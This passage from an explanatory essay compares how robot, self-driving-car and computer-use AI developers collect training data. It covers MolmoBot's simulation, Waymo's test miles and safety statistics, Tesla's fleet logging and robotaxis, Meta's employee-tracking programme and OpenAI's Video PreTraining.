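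*MolmoB0T* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI study that produced the 5,704 hours of simulated attempts, tests whether enough randomisation can make up for this. A program planned each movement, and the team kept only successful attempts. They estimate the computing cost at $2 to $5 per hour of robot data, or roughly $11,000 to $29,000 for the whole dataset. The same number of hours of teleoperation would cost about $400,000 at the lowest Chinese price.

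The researchers then ran 120 trials on real robot arms in four rooms. Their model put the right object in the right place 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data.

The researchers credit their data for the gap, but their own results suggest that the data explains only part of it. When they trained a copy of Physical Intelligence's older π0 design on the simulated data, it scored 46.5%, a good result for a model that had never seen data from a real robot. Most of the remaining gain must have come from the new model's design and its earlier training on images and text. The simulated data also concentrated on picking up and placing objects, the same skills the trials tested.

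Opening doors went less well. A wheeled robot grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, although hardware faults interfered.

The researchers left out cloth, rope, food, tight-fitting parts, liquids and loose materials such as grain because they consider today's simulators too inaccurate for them. A laundry robot or an espresso robot would have to handle several of these, so Physical Intelligence's method of practising on real shirts and coffee machines is hard to replace with simulation for now.

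## Waymo's test fleet

Goldberg cites Waymo as one example of a company whose robots learn from paid work, but for most of its first decade Waymo paid people to sit in its cars. Their wages were a tiny part of the programme's cost. Proving that the cars are safe takes far more miles than teaching them to drive, and the proof is still incomplete for fatal crashes.

### From test drivers to driverless taxis

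Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. By the end of 2015 its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. In autonomous mode software does the driving, but developers almost always kept a trained operator behind the wheel. The total reached 2 million miles in October 2016, 90% of them on city streets (Fortune, 2016). Two months later the project became a company called Waymo.

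Waymo began giving rides around Phoenix in April 2017, when its cars had driven nearly 3 million miles, according to Quartz's *Waymo's driverless cars have logged 10 million miles on public roads*. That November, with the total at 4 million, Waymo (2017) announced that it had put cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. The pace then increased. Segarra (2018), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Have Traveled 8 Million Miles on Public Roads*, reported 25,000 miles a day in July 2018, and Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) announced the 10 millionth mile that October. Waymo drove the next 10 million in about a year, according to VentureBeat.

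Waymo keeps a separate count of miles driven with no human driver, which it calls rider-only miles. Waymo (2023) reported on the first million in February 2023. Later totals come from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues; EVMagz; CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025); Waymo's *From the road* (2026); and the safety page that Waymo keeps up to date.

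| Date | Driverless miles so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 1 million | Waymo |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | Kusano and colleagues |
| June 2025 | 96 million | EVMagz |
| September 2025 | 127 million | CleanTechnica |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | Waymo |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | Waymo |

Paying customers account for the growth. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 weekly rides in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. When Waymo had driven about 170 million driverless miles, it was adding more than 4 million a week, as many as the test fleet drove from 2009 to November 2017.

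### The wage bill

At an average of 25 miles an hour, the speed Kalra and Paddock assume for a test fleet, Waymo's first 10 million test miles would have taken 400,000 hours. If each car carried two people paid $25 an hour, their wages would have totaled $20 million. The crew size and pay are guesses.

The assumed speed may be too high. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of human driving that covers 5.6 million miles in 447,000 hours, or 12.5 miles an hour. The data was selected partly for interesting situations, which probably tend to be slow ones, but early publicity also suggests a low speed. In 2016, 2 million miles were described as equal to 300 years of human driving, based on hours spent on the road. A year later, 4 million miles were described as equal to nearly 300 years, based on distance. If both comparisons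 are right, the cars went about half as fast as the average American driver. At 12.5 miles an hour, the wage bill doubles to $40 million.

Either sum is small next to the cost of the programme. Google spent $1.1 billion on self-driving software and hardware between 2009 and the end of 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech*. The figure became public by accident in Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit against Uber, when a court filing failed to redact one dollar amount in a lawyer's question. Waymo was using its costs to argue for damages, so it had a reason to count everything. The cars drove only 1.3 million of the 10 million miles in those years, so the wages for that period come to $2.6 million to $5.2 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the spending.

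Spending after 2015 is harder to estimate. *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Waymo had spent $3.5 billion. Wages for the first 10 million miles would be about 1% of that or less. The article also says that when Waymo first ran rides without a driver, a remote dispatcher monitored each car and a van followed it, so removing the driver didn't immediately save much labour.

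The software drove those 10 million miles while the operator watched, so they weren't demonstration data in the strict sense. VentureBeat calls them self-driven miles. The demonstrations came from stretches when the safety driver was steering, and Baniodeh and colleagues used only those. At $25 an hour, the 447,000 hours in their dataset cost $11 million with one person in the car and $22 million with two. Waymo probably recorded more hours, since the dataset is a sample.

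That comes to $25 to $50 per recorded hour, excluding the cost of the car, compared with up to $1,000 for an hour of teleoperation from Encord. A car records for as long as someone drives it. Nobody has to reset the scene between takes, and public roads provide a good deal of variety at no extra cost.

Data collection doesn't seem to have determined Waymo's timetable either. The first 10 million miles took more than nine years, but at the July 2018 pace they would have taken 400 days. Google could presumably have afforded more drivers much earlier, but it lacked software good enough to make use of them.

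### What imitation missed

Waymo researchers found that copying people was not enough to produce a good driver. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a model on about 60 days of continuous human driving, cut into as many as 30 million overlapping examples. The driving took 1,440 hours, or at most $72,000 in wages on the assumptions above.

The model worked from a simple overhead map rather than camera images. Other software built this map from the sensor readings. The map showed the lanes, the traffic lights, the planned route and a box for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The model had to predict the path that the human driver took next, and a separate controller turned the predicted path into steering and braking.

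With behavioural cloning alone, the model handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes, but it often got stuck behind or hit parked cars that narrowed the street. Bansal and colleagues attributed the general problem to compounding error, because the data from their expert drivers contained no examples of drifting towards a kerb or crashing.

The model could also learn the wrong lesson from good driving, because one of its inputs was the car's own recent path. In the recordings, a car about to stop at a stop sign had usually begun to slow down, so a model could predict the stop from the slowing without using the sign. On the road, such a model never starts to slow down and so never stops. The researchers hid the past path in half of the training examples, which forced the model to rely on its other inputs.

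They then made three further changes:

1. They added artificial disturbances. A program took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human driver had ended up. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road, and the researchers kept those.
2. They added penalties to the training score. The model lost points when the box it predicted for its own car overlapped another vehicle or the edge of the road. Without the disturbances these penalties would soon have had little effect, because the real recordings contained no collisions.
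3. For a random half of the examples, they switched off the reward for copying the human, so that only the penalties and a few related measures counted.

The team tried each version in 20 simulated variations of each situation.

| Training | Hit the parked car | Got back on course after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half the time | Never |
| With disturbances | About half the time | At least half the time |
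| With disturbances and penalties | About half the time | At least half the time |
| With all three changes | 10% | Every time |

The penalties barely improved results on the parked-car test until the researchers also gave imitation less weight in training. The final model wasn't the best on every test, and when it came up behind a much slower car, it was sometimes too aggressive in passing and grazed the edge of the road. It handled turns and stop signs in a real car, but Bansal and colleagues say it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

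The disturbances taught the model to recover from its own mistakes, as the expert does in DAgger, but a computer generated them at almost no cost. It could do so because geometry determines how a car can return to the middle of a lane. A program can rarely compute such a recovery for a month-long project that has gone wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also found that a common test of such models can be misleading. On recordings of human driving, the imitation-only model predicted the driver's path more accurately than the final model did, even though it drove far worse. In this kind of test, called open-loop, the model's output doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated or real car, so its mistakes affect the situations it has to handle later.

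### Half a million hours

By 2025 Waymo was training on about 300 times as many hours. Baniodeh and colleagues gave their models five seconds of a traffic scene and had them predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. They trained 84 models of different sizes to see how the results depended on computing power, and fitted the prediction error with

L(C) = aC^b + L∞,

where L is the error, C is the amount of computation used in training, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and L∞ is a floor that more computation doesn't remove. The error falls towards the floor with diminishing returns, as it did in EgoScale.

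They also worked out how to divide a computing budget, C, between model size and training data. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

Driving needs smaller models and more data than language does. At the same computing budget, the best driving model had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many hours of data to see enough of anything besides going straight. If so, the number of hours overstates how much there was to learn, as it does for a robot that packs one kind of box all day.

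Closed-loop driving also improved with scale. The team fine-tuned the models to follow a route and tested them in simulated traffic, counting a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training computation rose. Across larger and smaller versions of the same design, better prediction scores went with better driving. This is compatible with the ChauffeurNet result, because Bansal and colleagues were comparing different training methods. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of training computation to establish a scaling law for closed-loop driving.

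It is also unclear how long more data keeps helping. The floor in the equation might come from the true unpredictability of traffic or from the limited dataset and its overlapping examples. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its behavioural-cloning model levelled off at about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's dataset has 59.8 million half-minute segments, so the point at which more data stops helping evidently depends heavily on the model and the test.

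For anyone who pays for demonstrations, the most useful finding is that every 10 observed miles of other road users' travel were worth two to three miles of paid demonstration. A Waymo car records every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian around it, and each of them gives an unpaid demonstration of how to get through traffic. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on only these road users' paths and tested them on the Waymo car's path.

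The researchers caution that all the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so the other drivers were on the same streets at the same times as the safety driver. Footage from a camera on a lamp post might be less useful. But even a poor exchange rate is attractive when the observed miles are free. Waymo excluded all driving by its own software from its scaling study for quality reasons, so by that standard its taxis produce no demonstrations, but they still record other people's driving. If a taxi records on average one mile of someone else's driving for each mile of its own, 271 million driverless miles would be equivalent to 54 to 81 million demonstrated miles, or roughly 10 to 15 times the 5.6 million in the scaling study. This estimate applies the exchange rate far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it.

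### Simulated miles

Waymo has long driven much further in simulation than on roads. Google's simulator was already covering 3 million miles a day in 2016. In July 2019, *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (Leftlane News, 2019) reported a thousand simulated miles for every real one. The true ratio was probably nearer 600 to one, since the fleet had passed 10 million road miles nine months earlier and kept driving. By April 2020, Waymo had simulated over 15 billion miles and was adding about 20 million a day, as many as its cars had driven on public roads in 11 years (Waymo, 2020).

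Much of this was real driving, replayed and altered. In the ChauffeurNet tests, a program replayed a recorded stretch of road for a few seconds and then let the model drive. When the car left its recorded path, the program redrew the map from the new position. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so they couldn't brake for a car that wasn't where the human driver had been. The tests by Baniodeh and colleagues added simulated road users that had learned to react by imitating real ones. Waymo's engineers also vary recorded encounters to make them harder, which VentureBeat reports they call "fuzzing", so one near miss on the road can become thousands of tests.

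Waymo (2021) describes a later simulator, SimulationCity, that generates whole journeys, such as a 20-minute taxi ride across San Francisco or an 11-hour freight run from Phoenix to Dallas. It uses data from more than 20 million miles of Waymo's own driving. For events that Waymo's cars had rarely or never encountered, it also uses outside records of crashes and everyday driving.

Simulation works better for driving than for robots that handle laundry. Cars are supposed to avoid contact, so a driving simulator can mostly leave out the friction and soft materials that make robot hands hard to simulate. The hard part is simulating how other people behave, and recordings of traffic help with that. But a simulated mile is only as realistic as the simulator, and Waymo can't show that its cars are safe by adding up miles from a program that its own engineers wrote.

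### Miles for proof

Training a self-driving car and showing that it is safe require different driving data. Unusual miles are more useful for training than routine ones, and a developer can discard most of the routine miles. Bansal and colleagues, for example, removed all highway driving and stretches where the car stood still. A safety evaluation must include routine miles because it measures how often something goes wrong in ordinary service. The software must also be driving, so a safety driver's demonstrations can't be used as evidence of safety.

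Proving safety also takes more miles, because fatal crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock start from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, which gives 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or F = 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous as a human driver, its chance of driving one mile without a death would be 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without one would be (1 − F)^n.

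For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that such a car would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death is therefore either safer than human drivers or has had luck that comes up one time in 20. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Paying two people in each car $25 an hour each would cost $550 million, about 25 times the estimate for Waymo's half a million hours of demonstrations. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

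### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's driverless total to June 2026 was 3.7 million miles short of 275 million. The fleet drives more than 3.7 million miles a week, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million since, but that alone doesn't meet the test.

The test requires that nobody died. At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Waymo's safety page doesn't give the actual number, and it groups fatal crashes with those that caused serious injury. It reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three crashes instead of the expected 58, and any of the three might have been fatal. Under the version of the formula that allows for failures, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

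The benchmark is also too crude for this fleet. The rate of 1.09 covers every kind of road and vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas without much snow. Waymo advises against using a national average, and in its own data human drivers' rate of serious crashes is nearly four times as high on the San Francisco streets where it operates as on those in Phoenix. Driverless Future also objects that Kalra and Paddock count deaths rather than fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. Using the site's count of fatal crashes raises the target to about 300 million miles.

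The formula also assumes that the chance of a death per mile never changes, but Waymo keeps changing its software and hardware. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, and that most of its miles are recent. Nearly two thirds do date from the 12 months to June 2026. Even so, a good record for last year's software is only indirect evidence that next year's will be safe.

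Meeting the test would show that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers, but not how much safer they are. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a fleet's death rate equaled the human one, estimating it to within 20% would require 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 42 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists other estimates, from 5 billion to 30 billion miles depending on the improvement to be shown. It criticizes the models behind them for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for so few crashes. If Waymo's cars are far safer than human drivers, showing it will take fewer miles. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

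Waymo has plenty of data on injuries, which are much more common than deaths. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. That is a reduction of 82%, which is too large to be chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports, published the data, and followed methods from peer-reviewed papers.

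Some safety specialists still dispute what such averages can show. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, warns against comparing cars in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day. The post also argues that a good overall rate can hide places or situations where the risk is concentrated. More miles from the same five areas would make the average there more certain but provide little evidence about safety in a city with snow.

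## Tesla's customer fleet

Tesla gets driving data from cars that its customers buy and drive themselves, whereas Waymo bought the cars in its test fleet and paid the people who sat in them. Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026) reports that Tesla had delivered more than 10 million cars by the end of September 2026 and had 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This software steers, brakes and accelerates while the customer watches the road and takes over when necessary. Some of the customers who produce Tesla's data also pay Tesla for FSD, which costs $99 a month by subscription in the United States, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026).

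Tesla collects data by fleet logging, in which customers' cars record their ordinary driving. This let it avoid a problem that holds back robot companies, whose robots need data to become useful but must be useful before customers will put them to work and generate that data. People wanted Tesla's cars for ordinary driving, and the cars could record it long before Tesla's software could drive well. Tesla still pays to transmit, store and label the recordings, but an extra hour of driving costs it almost nothing.

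### From a mistake to a new model

A Tesla can't upload everything its cameras capture. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Tesla's training computer, describes a Tesla dataset of about 1 million 10-second clips that took up 1.5 petabytes. At that rate of 1.5 gigabytes per clip, an hour of driving would fill 540 gigabytes.

Tesla's engineers write triggers, small programs that run in the car and save a clip when they detect a particular situation. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described them in a 2021 talk. His team had more than 200 triggers according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), and 221 according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Some fired when the cameras and radar gave conflicting readings of an object, and others detected tunnel entrances or cars with something on the roof.

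Dynamically Typed half-jokingly suggests a 222nd trigger, for a truck that is carrying unlit traffic lights. With that truck as the example, one cycle would go roughly like this:

1. A car behind the truck reports a row of traffic lights moving down the road. An engineer finds the mistake in the logs.
2. The engineer writes a trigger that fires when a traffic light seems to move along with the traffic, and Tesla sends it to customers' cars.
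3. Cars that meet such a truck upload a clip. According to CleanTechnica (2021), a clip can last 45 seconds to a minute and includes GPS and motion readings as well as video.
4. On Tesla's servers, neural networks that are too slow to run in a car work out what the clip shows. Human annotators help, and in 2021 the old radar readings did too.
5. Engineers retrain the driving software's network with the labelled clips, and test it on difficult clips until it stops making mistakes.
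6. Tesla installs the new network in customers' cars in shadow mode, which means that it runs silently and controls nothing. A program compares its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. The disagreements show engineers what to fix in the next cycle.

Karpathy's team spent four months developing the triggers and went through seven rounds of this.

A million 10-second clips come to about 2,800 hours, slightly less than AgiBot World. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, they would drive 120 million hours in four months, so Tesla would have kept about one hour of every 43,000 driven. The fleet was valuable mainly because engineers could search it for the few scenes they needed. Labelling remained a bottleneck. Electrek (2021) reported that in late 2021 Karpathy described a labelled dataset of more than 100,000 items alongside an "infinity-sized" store of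 unlabelled clips.

Those clips taught Tesla's networks to recognise and locate objects, so they weren't demonstration data in the strict sense. The labels recorded where a truck was, but not what the driver did about it, and programmers wrote much of the driving behaviour by hand. For version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla instead trained a single network end to end to turn video into driving commands. Tesla was early to this approach, which InsideEVs (2026) says now dominates the industry. End-to-end training is much closer to behavioural cloning, because the driver's own actions serve as the label. This makes labelling cheaper, but the model learns from however the driver happens to drive.

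### Billions of supervised miles

Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) gives the distance that customers drove with FSD switched on:

| Period | Miles |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 million |
| 2022 | 80 million |
| 2023 | 670 million |
| 2024 | 2.25 billion |
| 2025 | 4.25 billion |
| First 50 days of 2026 | 1 billion |

The total on Tesla's safety page had reached 8.4 billion miles by then. Teslarati's forecast of about 10 billion in 2026 is too low. At 20 million miles a day, the total would have passed 10 billion in May and reached about 14 billion by early December. The true figure may be higher, because FSD subscriptions have grown by more than half since the end of 2025, when there were 1.10 million, according to Tesla's filing for the second quarter of 2026.

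Paying one driver per car to cover 20 million miles a day would cost $20 million a day, at the speed and wages assumed earlier for Waymo's test fleet.

However, the software is driving on these miles, so most of them aren't demonstrations either. Tesla gets demonstrations when customers drive with FSD off or take over from it. Takeovers give Tesla a free version of the corrections that Physical Intelligence pays operators to make. But a customer's takeovers are harder to interpret than an operator's, because the customer may have taken over for reasons unrelated to the software's driving, such as wanting to stop for coffee.

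### The robotaxi service

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat and other cars following, according to InsideEVs (2026). It gave its first rides with no employee aboard on 22 January 2026, in a single car. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* relays claims that the monitors had only moved to a car behind. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be operating without supervision.

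By early November the service covered Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, with no employee in any of the cars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Later that month, Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) put the number of cities at eight. The fleet consists of Model Ys and Cybercabs. The Cybercab is a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

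Texas has published a register of driverless vehicles since May. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported the first count, and Teslarati reported the November count.

| Date in 2026 | Tesla vehicles | Waymo vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 42 | 577 |
| 17 November | 1,507 | 1,321 |

A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. At the end of November, a Tesla board member claimed about 700 robotaxis in Austin and 1,000 in Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026). The fleet drives about 230,000 miles a day, according to IT之家, which allows a rough check. In early 2026, Waymo had around 3,000 cars and drove about 4 million miles a week, or 190 miles per car per day. At that rate, Tesla would need 1,200 cars to cover its mileage, so well over a thousand are probably running with no employee aboard.

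On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total might include supervised rides or testing. But driverless rides alone could account for it. They had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, and the fleet's daily distance then almost tripled between mid-October and early December, which would add roughly 8 million more.

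### Whether the largest log wins

Waymo had driven about 4 million test miles by 2017, when it first put cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla didn't carry passengers without an employee until 2026, by which time its customers had driven more than 7 billion miles with FSD. Waymo's service is still much larger. It gives more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen American cities, according to the German report *NASDAQ-Titel Tesla-Aktie schwächer* (2026), and had driven 271 million driverless miles by June. A large driving log is evidently not enough to put a company ahead, and a company can start a driverless service with a small log.

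Tesla says the service it is building can grow faster than Waymo's. Its cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also carry lidar, a more expensive sensor that measures distance with lasers. Tesla sells the Cybercab for $29,990. Customers can already use FSD across North America and in nine EU countries, but they have to supervise it. The robotaxi area in Austin grew by 56% in its latest expansion, to 689 square miles, although IT之家 notes that customers can't order a ride in all of it. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, told analysts on an October call that the company had a clear path to millions of robotaxis, but he gave no timetable.

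In July, Elluswamy claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles (Smart Cities Dive, 2026), and Tesla reached 10 million less than five months later. Waymo took eight months to go from 1 million driverless miles to 7.1 million. Musk had said that safe driverless operation at scale might take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, and Tesla's service grew rapidly in the months after FSD probably passed that total. The timing is consistent with his guess, but a single coincidence is weak evidence that the data caused the growth.

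Musk's forecasts have also been far too optimistic. In May 2025 he expected about 1,000 robotaxis within a few months, but it took about a year and a half. Tesla can now build Cybercabs faster than it can put them into service, according to Teslarati's *Tesla has a Cybercab problem nobody saw coming* (2026), so a shortage of cars isn't holding it back. In October, when FSD had probably driven more than 13 billion miles, Elluswamy said the main obstacles were still technical but might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

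Comparing Tesla with Waymo doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the companies differ in other ways. Lidar gives a Waymo car distances that a Tesla has to infer from images, so Tesla may need more data to become equally reliable. Many experts and competitors doubt that cameras alone are good enough in poor visibility. Waymo also maps its streets in detail beforehand. Tesla relies on Google for map data, and Elluswamy says the carmaker is building its own maps with help from the fleet, according to Teslarati's *Tesla is building its own maps to fix Navigation issues* (2026). Waymo might have needed far more than 4 million miles if it had used Tesla's sensors and maps.

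Remote staff also complicate the comparison, because frequent help can make weak software look capable and mileage totals don't show how often staff step in. Musk said in December that Tesla employees move stuck vehicles remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Waymo has remote staff too.

The companies may also accept different levels of risk. If two companies had equally good software, the less cautious one would remove its safety drivers first. US rules generally require a brake pedal, but a manufacturer can apply for an exemption that covers up to 2,500 vehicles. Tesla didn't apply and instead certified for itself that the Cybercab complies, which has led to a dispute with the safety regulator.

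Tesla's safety record is too short to show how much risk the company is taking. Tesla reported no injuries between 22 January and 18 October, according to a Chinese news summary, and its service had driven roughly 3 million driverless miles by then. Human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance at the rate Waymo gives for them, and a fleet with Waymo's own rate would have about two. The lack of reported injuries is encouraging, but a fleet as safe as Waymo's would still have about a one-in-seven chance of no injury crashes over that distance. Tesla may also be counting only injuries that its cars caused, whereas Waymo's rate includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

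A better test would vary the amount of data while keeping the car, sensors and training method the same. Baniodeh and colleagues came closer to this at Waymo, where increasing data and computation together improved driving, with diminishing returns.

### What the log contains

Customers don't plan their trips to collect useful data, so a passive log consists mostly of routine driving. Rare events make up a tiny share of the log, but a large enough fleet still encounters many. At the average American death rate, people driving 20 million miles a day would be involved in a fatal crash about every five days. At the same rate, the chance of a fatal crash over Waymo's first 10 million test miles would have been about one in ten. Access to such events is probably the best argument for a customer fleet. In *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*,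 codecompass00 also treats finding rare scenes as the purpose of Tesla's system.

Tesla still has to find these events among billions of routine miles. A trigger catches situations that an engineer thought to describe or in which two sources of information disagree. If the old network, the new network and the driver all fail to notice a cyclist, there is no disagreement to detect, and the car may never send the clip. Customers also choose when to use FSD and probably switch it off on roads where they don't trust it, so Tesla likely has the least data on how FSD drives in the conditions it handles worst.

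Tesla's customers also vary in how well they drive. This mattered little when Tesla used the clips only to train a network to recognise objects, because a bad driver's cameras film a truck as clearly as a good driver's. It matters more for a model that learns to copy the driver. Tesla can throw out clips that show speeding or sudden braking, but someone who looks at a phone for three seconds on an empty road produces a recording that looks like careful driving. Recordings of office work would be even harder to filter, because a bad decision may not cause visible trouble for weeks.

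## Recording computer work at Meta and elsewhere

An office worker's computer can record what the worker does, much as a customer's Tesla records driving. In April 2026 Meta began logging its American employees' computer work to train AI agents. It stopped two months later, after an employee found that the whole company could read the data. Other developers have paid people to record computer tasks, or have trained software to work out what people were doing in existing online videos. Most of the tasks these developers describe last seconds or minutes.

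### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta announced the programme, the Model Capability Initiative, in an internal memo. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work applications and websites. Employees could contribute just by doing their jobs. According to the memo, Meta's models struggled with basic computer tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

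Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that no pool of really valuable agent data existed and that developers would have to work out how to produce it.

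Meta was already paying its employees, so an extra hour of recording cost it little more than storage and processing. The company hasn't said how many hours it collected. But for every 10,000 employees who used the listed applications for 30 hours a week, the software could have recorded 300,000 hours a week, or about 2.7 million hours between the announcement and the pause. That is nearly three times the size of NVIDIA's Human-1M.

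Many employees objected. When one asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a work laptop. The software could observe Gmail, and he suggested that worried employees avoid checking personal email at work. Meta excluded its European staff because privacy and labour laws there prevent this kind of tracking. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and some employees feared that the recordings would train their replacements.

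More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* adds that the software drained laptop batteries and used a lot of data on home internet connections.

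In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request an exemption. Entrepreneur describes the exemptions as available to anyone who objected, but IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* says Meta would grant them only under specific conditions. The petition's supporters still wanted the company to end the programme.

Meta paused its employee mouse-tracking programme on 22 June because of a security flaw. It had learned of the flaw on 18 June, and its first attempt at a fix failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*).

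The programme was still on hold in mid-September. Meta told reporters that it had not permanently cancelled the programme and that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them, so there are no results to judge them by.

### What the logs could have taught

Choosing from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut takes a few seconds at most, so millions of hours of ordinary office work would contain a great many examples of both, in more applications than any paid recording project is likely to cover. The programme was probably well designed for the purpose in Meta's memo.

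To teach an agent to run a project, a developer would also have needed to know which of an employee's actions belonged to the same project, what the employee was trying to achieve, and whether they succeeded. None of the reports suggests that Meta linked weeks of activity in this way. An engineer may switch between three projects in a morning, and a chronological log mixes them together. Part of the work happens in meetings, on paper or on a colleague's computer.

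The raw logs may still have contained more than the memo implied. IBTimes UK, citing Reuters, reports that an employee used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse the log files. The analysis suggested that the software also recorded code changes, websites visited and clipboard activity. Meta's management disputed this without giving a detailed technical explanation. If the employee was right, Meta could have matched people's clicks to the resulting code, and two months of logs could cover one or two month-long projects per person.

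The parts of a log that explain a long project also tend to be the most sensitive. A team may decide to abandon its plan in a private conversation, and a performance review may contain the only written judgement of how the work turned out. If a company removes such material to protect its staff, it is left mostly with recordings of people operating software. Pauses and exemptions also cause gaps. If two members of a five-person team decline to take part, the recording of the team's project will be incomplete.

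An employer can avoid some of this by collecting finished work instead. Roytburg says that OpenAI reportedly used the data company Handshake AI to ask contractors for real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, with confidential details removed. These files are examples of good work, but they don't record how people produced it.

### Inferring actions from video

The web already holds a lot of video of people using computers, but it rarely comes with a record of what they typed or clicked. OpenAI found a way around this for the game Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make tools from them. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe the method:

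1. Contractors played the game while a program recorded the screen, every key press and every mouse movement.
2. The team used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which looks at the video before and after a given moment and infers what the player did at that moment.
3. They searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. A program filtered out segments from other game modes or with distractions such as the player's face in a corner, which left about 70,000 hours.
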